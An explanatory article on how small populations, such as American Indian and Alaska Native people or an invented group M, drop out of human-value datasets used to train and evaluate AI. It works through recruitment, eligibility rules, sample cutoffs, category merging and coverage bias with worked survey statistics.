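# Which populations go missing from datasets of human values, and how far statistics can restore them

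## How a group can disappear from a dataset of human values

A value dataset is a collection of people's opinions, moral judgments or ratings of AI answers that developers and researchers use to train or evaluate AI systems. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, answer questions about religion, family, politics and grief, on which people disagree. Developers can use a value dataset to check whose views a model's answers resemble, or to change the answers. Each dataset is meant to represent a larger population, such as the adults of a country, the speakers of a language or occasionally everyone, but some groups in that population never appear in it. The causes often look routine, such as a minimum number of respondents, a requirement to read English or recruitment through a website, and they tend to affect small groups most. Statisticians can correct part of the problem, and how much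 they can correct depends on the point at which the group dropped out.

### Three kinds of value dataset

Opinion surveys are the oldest kind of values dataset. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset built from 2,556 multiple-choice questions in two long-running cross-national surveys, the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. One question is whether employers should favour a country's own people over immigrants when jobs are scarce.

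A newer kind of dataset records people's ratings of AI answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons. To create it, 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India read four answers to the same prompt and chose the one they preferred. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a chatbot about struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that affirms their faith, and others want a secular one.

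A third kind of dataset records responses to moral dilemmas. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and gathered 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' judgments with those decisions and finds that larger models come closer to the human pattern.

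### From answers to a score or a training signal

Somebody has to combine the answers before they can affect an AI system. This step, called preference aggregation, turns many people's judgments into one ranking, score, rule or training signal.

For an evaluation score, the procedure of Durmus and colleagues is typical. For each country and question, they compute the share of respondents who chose each option:

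share = (respondents in the country who chose the option) ÷ (respondents in the country who answered)

They then put the same question to the model, record the probability it assigns to each option, and compare the two distributions. The similarity score is one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, so identical distributions score 1. The average score over all questions is the model's similarity to that country. The calculation includes a country for a given question only if at least one person there answered it. Individual answers count only as part of a national average, which, as Durmus and colleagues acknowledge, hides a good deal of disagreement.

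For a training signal, developers usually fit a reward model, a program that assigns a number r to each answer so that the answers people preferred get higher numbers. The standard version, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the numbers to choices like this:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high r. The same r is used for everybody, so fitting it amounts to a vote. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) shows that, when raters differ in ways the model cannot see, the vote resembles a Borda count, in which an option earns a point for every rival a voter ranks below it. Few developers choose that rule on purpose. If the raters are also an unrepresentative group of contractors, the trained system optimises "an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences", in the words of *A Survey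 of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

Values surveys are now used to generate training data, so a gap in a survey can become a gap in what a model learns. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) uses a values survey of 92 countries to generate about 500,000 training examples that represent people in 20 of them.

### Whom the dataset stands for

The target population is the people whose values the dataset is said to represent. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement among human raters, follows survey methodology in recommending that this population be defined before anyone is recruited.

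*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) surveys 70 works, up to October 2026, on or near pluralistic alignment, the attempt to make AI systems reflect human disagreement instead of averaging it away. Wu and Bodhwani argue that a claim of success has no definite meaning until it states what the model should do with disagreement and whose judgments count as the reference. A model might match a country's overall answers and still misrepresent every group within it. In their constructed example, 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size choose option A. A model that swaps the two figures correctly predicts 50% for the whole population but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

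The sampling frame is the list or channel through which people in the target population can be recruited. The survey statistician Lohr gives a telephone directory as an example in *Coverage and Sampling*. Coverage is the percentage of the target population that the frame includes. Inclusion thresholds, which apply after the frame, are the rules that determine whether a person or group counts in the results.

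In an invented example, group M is 2% of a country's adults, and a company recruits a panel of 2,000 raters to represent the country. A proportional panel would include 40 members of M, but this one includes only 12. That makes M a sparse group, meaning it has too few respondents to estimate its average precisely.

### How little twelve respondents can show

Suppose the panel compares the two replies to the grieving user, and 9 of the 12 members of M choose the one that affirms faith. The direct estimate for M, the one made only from its own respondents, is 75%. Another twelve members would probably have produced a different figure. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically strays from the true value because of the luck of the draw. For a share p among n randomly chosen people, the variance is p(1 − p)/n and the standard error is its square root:

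variance = 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.0156

standard error = √0.0156 ≈ 0.125, or 12.5 percentage points

A common rule of thumb allows two standard errors on either side, which gives a range from 50% to 100%, so M may be evenly split or nearly unanimous. Of the other 1,988 raters, 795 choose the faith-affirming reply. The pooled estimate, the average over all raters, is 804 out of 2,000, or 40.2%, with a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points.

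The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many people. A standard error of 3 points for M would need about 208 members, which at 12 per 2,000 means a panel of nearly 35,000.

Dividing the data more finely does not automatically represent people better. An estimate by age, gender and religion together may rest on far fewer respondents than an estimate by gender alone, and a dataset that records all three may still have too few people in some combinations. Wu and Bodhwani conclude that a finer group is informative only when the data can support an estimate for it. In their table, which sorts the field by objective and reference group, 14 of the 38 entries concern subgroups, but the table does not show whether those subgroups were large enough to support an estimate.

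### Five ways to disappear

A group can disappear from a dataset because recruiters cannot reach it, its members fail an eligibility rule, it falls below a cutoff, an analyst merges it into "other", or its weight in the total is negligible.

A group can disappear from a dataset at the first step, when recruitment fails to reach it. Online recruitment leaves out the roughly two billion people who do not use the internet, and recruitment through a crowdwork platform, where people do small paid tasks, also leaves out everyone who has not signed up. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such platforms have limited global coverage even when researchers try to recruit widely. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues did try to recruit widely, and enlisted 1,500 people through the platform Prolific to converse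 with chatbots and rate the replies. Outside Britain and the United States, they opened 33 country studies, each in a country where Prolific had more than one eligible worker. Countries with one eligible worker or none got no study of their own, whatever their population.

Eligibility rules can exclude people whom recruiters could reach. PRISM required fluent English. Two-thirds of the comparisons in Community Alignment are in other languages, but the company that supplied the raters still screened them for some English, because the instructions were in English and its auditors had to read the raters' explanations. A Hindi speaker with no English therefore could not rate answers in Hindi. Zhang and colleagues say that the preferences may not represent populations where English is not spoken at all.

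A minimum-sample cutoff drops any group with fewer than a set number of respondents, usually because its standard error would be too large. The Moral Machine's comparison of countries used a cutoff of 100 respondents. The National Congress of American Indians, which represents tribal nations in the United States, has long dealt with this problem. Its *Data Disaggregation* calls American Indians and Alaska Natives the "Asterisk Nation" because official tables so often print an asterisk in place of their figure.

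A group can disappear when researchers merge it into a broader category, even though its members stay in the dataset. PRISM's participants described their ethnicity in their own words, and the researchers then sorted the descriptions into a few broad categories for analysis. Seventeen people were placed in "Other", and five remained in the follow-up sample of 530 that *PRISM-X* (2026) reports. An average over "Other" doesn't describe any particular group, since its members may have nothing in common except that they fit no other category. Merging can also shrink a group that has enough respondents. According to NCAI, the US Department of Education's 2007 guidance counts a Native student who is also Hispanic only as Hispanic, and a non-Hispanic Native student who selects a second race only as multiracial. The department has the information to count these students as Native but chose not to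 report it that way.

Negligible weight is the least visible of the five, because the group is present and correctly labelled. If the analyst deletes all twelve members of M, the pooled share for the faith-affirming reply falls from 40.2% to 40.0%. The reward model barely changes either. When fitted to the whole panel on this one comparison, it scores the secular reply 0.40 higher than the faith-affirming one, and without M the gap is 0.41. A model fitted to M alone reverses the preference and scores the faith-affirming reply 1.10 higher. Better recruitment does not solve this. With all 40 members present and the same 75% preference for the faith-affirming reply, the model fitted to the whole panel still scores the secular reply 0.38 higher.

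*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists this "minority erasure" among the predictable failures of training on averaged preferences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) adds that the losses accumulate for someone who is in the minority on several matters. The rules for building some datasets have the same effect. *LKValues* (2026), which collects the values of Sri Lankan society, includes a value only if more than half of respondents endorse it, so a group of M's size could never get a value included by itself. The paper acknowledges in its limitations section that this rule may exclude values that are important but less widely shared.

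An experiment by Kirk and colleagues suggests that a good overall result can conceal harm to an excluded group. They drew groups of 100 raters from census-matched samples, let each group pick its favourite chatbot by average rating, and measured how well the choice suited everyone else. All-white groups appeared to choose better for the population at large than representative groups did, but their choices left non-white participants worse off.

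### Why unreachable and ineligible people leave no trace

Cutoffs, mergers and small weights all act on existing records, so anyone with the raw file can restore the asterisked row, split "Other" apart or give M more weight. But people whom recruiters never reached, or who were screened out, have no row to restore, and the file looks complete without them.

The standard error doesn't show that a group is missing, because it is calculated only from the people who answered. *Total Survey Error framework*, a textbook chapter, explains that coverage error depends on how the frame relates to the target population and not on which sample the researchers draw. Interviewing everyone in the frame would leave it unchanged. A dataset with 40 million decisions can have tiny standard errors and still contain no information about people who never saw the website.

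Detecting such an absence requires comparing the dataset with an outside figure. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large public collection of chatbot conversations, and compared their languages with estimates for the world's internet users. English accounted for 76.3% of the conversations but about 25.9% of users. Arabic accounted for 5.2% of users, so the sample should have included about 31 Arabic conversations, but it included one. If the difference were due to chance alone, a count that low would occur less than once in a trillion samples. The comparison is limited because many Arabic speakers may have chosen to write in English, and the estimates also exclude people without internet access.

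The same check works for M only because a census puts it at 2% of adults. A random draw of 2,000 would include 40 members on average, with a standard deviation of about 6, so a count of 12 is far too low to be explained by chance. The check also requires the dataset to record who belongs to M. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where visitors compare chatbot answers. The site collects no demographic information, to protect privacy and make taking part easy. As a result, nobody can work out from the data which groups are missing, or reweight the ones that are there.

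Even a successful check shows only how many people are missing, not how they would have answered. An analyst can count each of M's twelve raters as 3.3 people to bring the group up to its proper 40, but this assumes that the twelve resemble the missing 28. The method can't restore a group with no raters, because there are no answers to weight.

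## Defining the target population and the groups to be counted

Group M should have had 40 members on the panel but had 12. To find out at which stages the other 28 were lost, an analyst needs a description of the target population, a list of the groups in it, and a count of how many members of each group remain after every stage. An analyst who writes the description and list after recruitment may be tempted to define the population as the people who took part.

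"The people of the country" is too vague to define a count because it doesn't specify whether to include foreign residents, prisoners or citizens living abroad, and each choice changes the total. The United States is debating whom to include in its own census. In September 2026, the Census Bureau proposed excluding non-citizens without a green card from the count that determines each state's seats in Congress, according to The Census Project's *Census Bureau Announces Sweeping Changes to Decennial Census* (2026). A company that builds a dataset of human values must make a similar choice, such as whether to include all adults or only those who use its chatbot.

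### Following group M through each stage

Suppose the country has a million adults, of whom 20,000 belong to M. The company recruits over the internet, which reaches half of M and 90% of everyone else. Recruits must also be able to read the language of the instructions, which half of M and 95% of everyone else can do. Suppose for now that being online and reading the language are independent within each group, so half of M's online members can read the instructions.

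| Stage | Members of M | Everyone else | M's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target population | 20,000 | 980,000 | 2.00% |
| Online | 10,000 | 882,000 | 1.12% |
| Online and able to read the language | 5,000 | 837,900 | 0.59% |
| Recruited to the panel | 12 | 1,988 | 0.60% |
| Recorded as M in the data | 12, or 0 if the form has no option for M | – | – |
| Reported separately, with a cutoff of 100 respondents | 0 | – | – |

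A quarter of M (0.5 × 0.5) and 85.5% of everyone else (0.9 × 0.95) are eligible, which gives:

M's share of eligible adults = (0.02 × 0.25) ÷ (0.02 × 0.25 + 0.98 × 0.855) ≈ 0.0059, or 0.59%

A random draw of 2,000 eligible adults would include 11.9 members of M on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.4. These two rules therefore produce a sample with about twelve members of M, even if the recruiter treats every applicant the same way.

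Removing either rule alone would recover only part of the loss. The company could expect about 22 members of M if it dropped the language requirement but still recruited only online, and about 21 if it kept the requirement but also reached everyone offline.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that being online and reading the language are independent. With everyone else's figures unchanged, about 24 members of M would reach the panel if the half that is online is also the half that reads the language, but none would if the online half is the half that cannot read it. Official statistics often provide only the two separate percentages, so to tell these cases apart the analyst needs survey data on both from the same people.

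A company could also eliminate the shortfall without recruiting more raters, by defining its target population as adults who are online and read the language. M is 0.59% of that population, so 12 raters is a proportional number. This definition is honest as long as nobody presents the results as the values of the whole country.

### Categories that remove groups before any data arrive

Good recruitment does not help a group that the questionnaire cannot record. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, an early dataset for comparing models' answers with those of groups inside one country. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 surveys that the Pew Research Center ran in the United States between 2017 and 2021. Pew invites households at random from a list of postal addresses, and it interviews people without internet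 access by phone or lends them tablets. The losses that halve M online should therefore be much smaller in these surveys.

The answer options still make some groups impossible to identify. The race question offers only White, Black, Asian, Hispanic and "Other", so an American Indian respondent has to choose "Other" or an option that describes some other part of their background. The sex question covers sex assigned at birth and offers only male and female, so an analyst who has only these categories cannot identify transgender people's answers.

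Santurkar and colleagues compared nine models, all now obsolete, with 60 groups. They numbered each question's options in order and measured how many steps, on average, a model's probability would have to move to match a group's answers. This is the Wasserstein distance. For a question with N options:

alignment = 1 − distance ÷ (N − 1)

They then averaged this score over all questions. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that puts all its probability on the next option, "a fair amount", scores 0.67, and a model that puts it all on "not at all" scores 0.

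All 60 groups were closer to the population as a whole than any model was. Santurkar and colleagues single out people over 65, widowed people, Mormons and frequent churchgoers as groups that all the models reflect poorly. But the gaps between groups are small. For example, OpenAI's davinci scored 0.777 for widowed people and 0.795 for people who had never married.

Recruitment may be part of the reason. Almost none of the raters described in an earlier OpenAI paper were over 65, and Santurkar and colleagues suggest that widowed and very religious people may be just as hard to find through crowdwork companies. But recruitment cannot be the whole reason, because davinci, which learned only from internet text, already scored lower for people over 65 (0.770) than for people under 30 (0.795). A later model that learned from raters, text-davinci-003, scored about 0.70 for both groups.

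Among the race options, "Other" had the lowest score for all nine models, but the category doesn't identify whose opinions the models were missing. Santurkar and colleagues also tested whether models came closer to a group's opinions when prompted to answer as one of its members. They tried 22 groups, including Hindus and Southerners, but not Mormons or "Other", a label that would give a model very little information about whom to represent.

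The "Other" category can be large. In the 2020 US census, "some other race" was the second largest racial group, and the people who chose it were overwhelmingly Hispanic, according to EPI, a US economic research institute. The census asked about Hispanic origin in a separate question, so people who regard Latino as their race found no obvious option in the race question. A large "Other" group usually means that the list of options needs changing. A write-in box helps if researchers keep the original answers, so that someone can sort them again with a better list. Giving "Other" a recruitment target, which quotas often omit, also helps.

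Adding options has its own cost, because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of respondents. OpinionQA records twelve attributes. Multiplying their numbers of options gives the number of cells, or combinations of characteristics:

4 regions × 2 sexes × 4 age bands × 6 levels of education × 5 races × 2 citizenship statuses × 6 marital statuses × 12 religions × 6 levels of religious attendance × 4 party affiliations × 5 income bands × 5 political ideologies = 82,944,000

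The largest of the 15 surveys had 10,221 respondents, or one for every 8,100 cells, so more than 99.98% of the cells were empty. More interviews would not solve this, since the country has only about three adults per cell.

Combining even three attributes can leave too few respondents in each group. Age, race and religion make 240 cells, with an average of 43 respondents per cell in the largest survey and about 11 in the smallest, roughly the size of M on the panel. OpinionQA avoids this problem by taking one attribute at a time, so a widowed Mormon aged 70 contributes to three separate averages, but there is no figure for people who are all three. GlobalOpinionQA only averages whole countries. Anyone listing groups to count therefore has to choose the few combinations that matter for the dataset's purpose and accept that the others will have no estimate of their own.

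### American Indian and Alaska Native people in US statistics

The categories in US official statistics fit Native people badly. Many Native people regard being Native as citizenship of one of the 574 tribes the federal government recognises, but federal forms treat it mainly as a race. The National Congress of American Indians advises users of federal data to ask which "definition of Indian" the data use, and does not favour any single definition.

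The usual race categories work poorly for people who belong to more than one. According to Brookings' *Why the federal government needs to change how it collects data*, the 2020 census classified 87% of white Americans, 88% of Black Americans and 83% of Asian Americans as one race alone, but only 39% of American Indians and Alaska Natives. Many agencies and researchers, including the Department of Education, count people as Native only if they are Native alone and not Hispanic, so they include only 23% of Native people.

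Merging can then push a group below a cutoff it would otherwise have passed. If a survey interviews 100 Native people and 23 remain in the Native category, the standard error roughly doubles. Marketplace's *Why federal government data under represent Native Americans* (2023) quotes Robert Maxim of Brookings, who calls the result an "artificially small sample" and says it has kept Native workers out of figures such as the monthly jobs report. Marketplace (2024) reports that the 2024 federal standards, which make "Hispanic or Latino" an option in a combined race and ethnicity question, could obscure Native people further. An agency that keeps its old counting practices could count anyone who ticks both Native and Hispanic as multiracial.

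The choice of category can change the estimate as well as the sample size. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, reported that Native life expectancy fell by nearly seven years between 2019 and 2021, but it counted only people who were Native alone and not Hispanic. According to Brookings, a later analysis by the economists Jeffrey Burnette and Matthew Gregg included everyone recorded as Native, alone or in combination, and found a fall closer to four years. Both figures are useful, because the broad definition represents far more Native people but on its own would have hidden how badly the pandemic hit the narrower group. Analysts can calculate both if they keep every answer each person gives.

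Suppression can also hide a change that the data can reliably show. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) surveys about 60,000 households a month, and Native people make up about 1% of the labour force. BLS published only annual and multi-year figures for them until 2022, when it released a monthly series going back to 2003. The series shows that Native unemployment rose from 7.4% in March 2020 to 28.6% in April, while the national rate rose from 4.4% to 14.7%. BLS says that with a sample this small, a monthly change has to be around 3 percentage points to be statistically significant, and the Native rate rose by 21 points. BLS had the survey answers at the time but did not publish the monthly rate for almost two years. For more detailed analysis, it combines several years of surveys, which makes the sample larger but would blur a sudden change like this one.

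State governments left similar gaps during the pandemic. *Disparities Made Invisible* found that 64% of states did not report Native data for at least one COVID-19 measure. The Urban Indian Health Institute, a Native research organisation, graded the states on their data. Its *Data Genocide of American Indians and Alaska Native in COVID-19 Data* attributes the gaps to poor standards of collection and reporting, and notes that states were obliged to track race and ethnicity.

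All these comparisons need a reliable population count, like the census figure of 2% for M. NCAI describes undercounts of Native people, especially young people and those living on or near reservations, in the American Community Survey, a large survey the Census Bureau runs between censuses. Such an undercount makes a panel look more representative than it is. If a census had missed a quarter of M and put it at 1.5% of adults, the analyst would expect 30 members of M on the panel instead of 40 and underestimate the shortfall by ten people.

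The census figure may also disappear. The September 2026 proposal would remove the questions on race and ethnicity from the 2030 census. Race has been part of the census since 1790, according to MPR News' *Trump's proposed changes to the 2030 census raise concerns from Native leaders* (2026). In *What Proposed 2030 Census Changes Could Mean for Native Communities*, an article for the Native American Rights Fund, Fosha (2026) warns that Native people could become "statistically invisible". The public could comment on the proposal until November 2. If the change goes ahead, dataset builders could still ask their raters whether they are Native, but would have no 2030 census count to compare the answers with.

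### Data without demographics

*compar:IA*, the French government's chatbot comparison site, has the opposite problem, with plenty of answers but no demographics. By February 2026 visitors had entered more than 600,000 prompts and cast more than 250,000 votes. Visitors tick a box to consent to the reuse of the data and can start without creating an account. If an analyst drew up M's table for this site, every row about the participants would be blank.

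Privacy is one of the team's reasons for not asking, and it is a serious concern because the site publishes people's prompts, which are often about their own lives. A language model checks each conversation for personal data before publication, and the team withholds any conversation where the model finds some, about 5% of the total. Attaching age, region and ethnicity to the remaining conversations would make their writers easier to identify. The risk is greatest for small groups, since a region and an age band might narrow the possible writers from M down to two or three people. SAMHSA's *Tribal Data*, a page from the US agency for mental health and substance use, describes the same difficulty with Native health data, where small samples make agencies wary of sharing anything.

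The team believes its users tend to be people already interested in AI or digital tools. It also promotes the site through schools, and a national digital-skills platform was expected to bring in more than 1.5 million students in 2026. But without knowing which votes came from students, nobody can correct for having too many of them, or tell whether a model ranks first because it appeals to French speakers generally or because it helps with homework.

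The site may later invite users to give a few broad details about themselves. Broad categories would protect privacy better, but they would probably put M back into "Other". The team could instead run a short anonymous survey of a random sample of visitors and keep it separate from the conversations. If enough visitors replied, the survey could show that M makes up, say, 0.6% of visitors instead of 2%. Nobody could use it to reweight the votes, because no vote would be linked to a group.

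## Checking who can be reached: internet access and recruitment pools

Everyone who votes on a chatbot comparison site has internet access, so people who are offline drop out before the site's builders make any choice of their own. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates each year how many people that is. In November 2026, ITU (2026) put the number of internet users at 6.3 billion, or 76% of the world's population, which leaves 2 billion people offline. The gap between rich and poor countries is much wider than the gaps by sex, age or place:

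| Population | Share using the internet |
|---|---|
| High-income countries | 93% |
| Low-income countries | 32% |
| Men | 79% |
| Women | 74% |
| People aged 15 to 24 | 86% |
| Everyone else | 74% |
| Urban residents | 82% |
| Rural residents | 63% |

Mobile networks of at least 3G standard reach 97% of the world's population, so at least seven in eight offline people live within range of one. Price is one obstacle to getting online. In the least developed countries, the median price of a basic mobile data package is 6.1% of average national income per person, compared with 1.2% worldwide.

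The figure for low-income countries is less certain than the others. Giga, a UN project that connects schools to the internet, cites a figure of only 23% from ITU's 2025 edition. ITU revises its earlier estimates when it gets better data, so part of the nine-point rise may be a correction.

The figures also depend on how often someone has to go online to count as a user. In surveys of 38 African countries in 2024 and 2025, half of respondents used the internet every day or a few times a week, and another 10% used it less often, according to Afrobarometer's *Africans increasingly online but digital safety remains low* (2026). Someone who goes online twice a month could in principle be recruited through a website, but is unlikely to sign up to rate chatbot answers.

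### Calculating coverage bias

Leaving people out changes a result only if they would have answered differently. As Gaia, Sala and Respi (2025), in *Internet Coverage Bias in Web Surveys in Europe*, explain, coverage bias depends on the share of the population outside the sampling frame and on the difference between the people inside and outside it. If u is the share of people who are offline, the true average for the population is:

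population average = (1 − u) × online average + u × offline average

A perfect web survey measures only the online average. Subtracting the population average from it gives the error:

coverage bias = online average − population average = u × (online average − offline average)

Suppose 50% of online people and 40% of offline people agree with a statement. In a country where 93% of people are online, a web survey overstates agreement by 0.07 × 10 = 0.7 percentage points, which is too small to matter for most purposes. In a country where 32% are online, it overstates agreement by 0.68 × 10 = 6.8 points. The survey would show 50% agreement in both countries, although the true figures are 49.3% and 43.2%. Anyone who used it to compare a model's answers with the two populations would wrongly conclude that the populations hold the same view.

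The same thing can happen between groups within a country. Half of group M is offline, compared with 10% of everyone else. If online and offline people differed by 10 points in both groups, the web estimate would be off by 5 points for M and 1 point for everyone else. The national estimate would be off by only about 1.1 points, because M is small.

### Where online and offline people disagree

The share of people who are offline is fairly easy to look up, but finding out how their answers differ from those of people online is harder, because someone has to interview them. The difference also varies from question to question.

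Pew Research Center's *Coverage Error in Internet Surveys* (2015) is one of the most direct tests of how survey results change when people who don't answer online are left out. Pew used nine waves of its American panel from 2014 and 2015, when 89% of US adults were online. After weighting, about 18% of the panel usually answered by post, because they were offline or because they could not or would not take surveys on the web. Pew calculated 406 results from everyone and again from the web respondents alone, weighting both versions to match the same population.

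Only nine of the 406 results differed by 5 points or more, and all nine concerned the internet or digital technology. Daily internet use, for example, was 82% in the web-only version and 69% in the full version. Another 353 results differed by 2 points or less. Political views were among the least affected, and scores on a ten-question index of ideology hardly changed in any age group.

These biases are small partly because few people responded by post. Of the postal respondents, 46% attended religious services at least weekly, compared with 34% of web respondents. By the formula, that 12-point difference produces a bias, before any weighting, of about 2 points when 18% of people are missing and about 8 points when 68% are missing. Pew's reassuring result therefore may not apply to countries where most people are offline.

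In the United States, limiting the survey to web users changed the results more for some groups than for others. Among people over 65, the share who felt very safe walking in their neighbourhood after dark was 10 points higher in the web-only version than in the full version, and interest in reading the Bible was 10 points lower. Adults under 30 showed no such differences. The web-only version also reversed the employment gap between Black and white adults. It put the employment rate at 65% for Black adults and 61% for white adults, while the full version put it at 54% and 62%.

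The evidence from Europe is similar. Gaia and colleagues compared internet users with all respondents in the Eurobarometer, a face-to-face survey that reached people with and without internet access in 28 countries. Between 2010 and 2019, the share of people online rose from 69% to 85%, and the differences shrank. By 2019, internet users were still 8.6% younger on average than respondents as a whole, but their average life satisfaction was only 1.4% higher, which is less than 0.06 of a point on the survey's four-point scale. Their assessment of the national economy differed by 0.8%.

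Other American research appears to show much larger differences. Dutwin and Buskirk (2017) picked 542 variables from several thousand in 15 US surveys because people with and without internet access differed on them by at least 10%. Gaia and colleagues report that on 122 of these variables, the figure for one population was at least double the figure for the other. Because the variables were chosen this way, the results show how large the differences can be but are little evidence of how common they are.

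The two populations repeatedly differ on religion. A Dutch study summarised by Gaia and colleagues found that internet users were less religious than people offline and less likely to support Christian parties, though the two groups had similar personality traits. *Ensuring Coverage of the Non-Internet Population in Probability-Based Panels* (Grotophorst, Dutwin and Bilgen, 2023) describes offline Americans as more religious, more sceptical of science and less trusting of politicians. A web panel that compares the two replies to the grieving user would therefore probably underestimate support for the reply that affirms faith.

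Most of these measurements come from countries where few people are offline. *(Mis-)information technology* (Cariolle, Elkhateeb and Maurel, 2022) used Afrobarometer data from 25 African countries to estimate how getting news online changes attitudes to democracy, with a method designed to separate this effect from other differences between users and non-users. It found that getting news online reduced demand for democracy. This is a causal effect, so it does not give the overall difference between online and offline people that the formula requires. But if going online itself changes opinions, an online person of the same age and education is an imperfect substitute for an offline one. Afrobarometer interviews both groups and asks about internet use, so an analyst can calculate the overall difference directly for any question in its surveys.

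### The smaller pool on a crowdwork platform

Most internet users never join a survey panel, and those who do are not typical. *Are we stepping into the future?*, a study of web-only surveys, finds that internet users have become much more like the general population, but that people who answer web surveys are still less like it than internet users as a whole. Recruiting through a crowdwork platform narrows the pool further, to people who have registered and want paid tasks.

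The size of the pool can limit recruitment even when the recruiter sets a quota for every group. In the invented country, 5,000 members of M are online and can read the instructions. If one in a hundred has joined the platform, the pool contains 50 members of M, and four-fifths of them would have to take part to fill M's 40 places. If only one in two hundred has joined, the pool contains 25, which is too few to fill the places however much the recruiter pays them.

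When Kirk and colleagues recruited for PRISM on Prolific in late 2023, they required fluent English and accepted only people who lived in the country where they were born, so that expatriates would not stand in for a country's residents. That left 100,585 eligible workers, about 70% of them in the United States or Britain. Africa had 6,584, all in South Africa, and Asia, not counting Israel, had 32.

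The birthplace rule removed nearly 11,000 workers and cut the Asian pool from 196 to 32. It was meant to exclude immigrants, who are part of the adult population in almost every country. Even so, 12% of participants turned out to live outside their country of birth, and Kirk and colleagues kept them.

Kirk and colleagues used quotas to stop the largest pools from dominating. Chile supplied 65 participants from 416 eligible workers, and Poland 14 from 2,850. An appendix shows that the 33 studies consist of the British and American ones, one for Asia, and 30 for individual countries elsewhere.

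Quotas could not fill gaps where Prolific had no eligible workers. PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries but lived in only 38. None lived in India, China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria or Brazil, the six most populous countries other than the United States. Only 31 participants were Muslim and five were Hindu, though Muslims and Hindus together make up well over a third of the world's population.

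For Britain and the United States, Kirk and colleagues could buy samples that Prolific matches to the census by age, sex and ethnicity. Prolific offered these samples only in these two countries and required at least 300 participants per sample. The matching was approximate. Prolific matched each characteristic separately, so a sample could have the right numbers of women and Asian people but too few Asian women. If a group's places took too long to fill, as those for people over 65 sometimes did, Prolific gave them to other groups.

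The American sample had too many white and middle-aged people and too few in a combined category of Hispanic, Indigenous, Middle Eastern and other participants. When Kirk and colleagues tried to correct the two samples by selecting a better-balanced subset, they had no Asian women aged 45 to 54 to include. They acknowledge that PRISM as a whole "still skews White, Western and educated". About 65% of participants were white, 59% had a degree and 7% were 65 or older.

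Other recruitment companies have similar problems. Koncel-Kedziorski, Joshi and Paek (2025) built *PRIMEX*, a dataset of opinions and the reasons people give for them, by recruiting 858 US residents through a firm that finds participants for product research. They tried to balance the sample by sex, age and region, but not by education or ethnicity, so graduates were still over-represented and Hispanic people under-represented.

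### Reaching people who are offline

A survey can reach offline people by giving them a device, telephoning them or sending an interviewer. Pew has used the first two methods. Some people in the Pew surveys behind OpinionQA answered on borrowed tablets, and Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) describes an August 2026 survey in which 169 of 5,166 respondents answered by telephone.

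Grotophorst and colleagues prefer telephones, since free equipment does little for people who do not want to be online. They cite European studies in which offline households joined panels less often than others even when offered free equipment. They also cite a 2021 US government survey in which 58% of households without internet use at home gave lack of need or interest as the main reason, compared with 18% who said it cost too much.

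Grotophorst and colleagues work at NORC, the research organisation that runs the AmeriSpeak panel, which offers telephone interviews. They report that 16% of AmeriSpeak households are "non-Internet", compared with a government figure of 9.7% nationally. But their count includes households that go online only through a mobile phone, and the government's does not. The comparison therefore does not show that AmeriSpeak has enough people with no internet access at all.

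People may also give more socially acceptable answers to a telephone interviewer than to a screen, which matters for questions about morality or religion. Chatbot replies are also hard to compare by telephone. The average reply in PRISM is 89 words long, and participants compared up to four at once, so an interviewer would have to read out up to about 350 words, and the listener would have to remember the first reply by the end of the last.

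In low-income countries, only 57% of people aged 10 and over own a mobile phone, according to ITU, so telephone surveys also leave a large gap. Face-to-face interviews, which the World Values Survey uses in most countries, avoid this problem. Afrobarometer's *Digital divide in Africa closing but participation in digitalised economy still uneven* (2025) describes face-to-face interviews with 1,200 to 2,400 adult citizens per country, in the language each respondent chooses. An interviewer could also show people chatbot answers on a tablet, so respondents would not need their own internet connection.

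Even so, a face-to-face sample of this size would be expected to include only 24 to 48 members of a group like M. The interview method can also change between rounds of the same survey. Gaia and colleagues stopped their analysis at 2019 because the Eurobarometer moved to web-only interviews in some countries from 2020. An analyst who combines later rounds with earlier ones could mistake the loss of offline respondents for a change in public opinion.

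### People whom these surveys still miss

Being able to reach people does not mean that they will answer. The postal file from which Pew draws its sample covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the US population, but most people who receive an invitation never join the panel. Pew reports the share who remain at each step:

0.12 answer the recruitment survey × 0.74 agree to join × 0.40 are still active × 0.92 answer this survey ≈ 0.03

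The result is a cumulative response rate of 3%. The coverage formula also applies to nonresponse, with u as the share of people who do not respond. When u is 97%, even a 2-point difference between respondents and nonrespondents biases the estimate by almost 2 points before weighting. Nonresponse also affects face-to-face surveys. The Eurobarometer's response rate in Finland was 17% in 2019.

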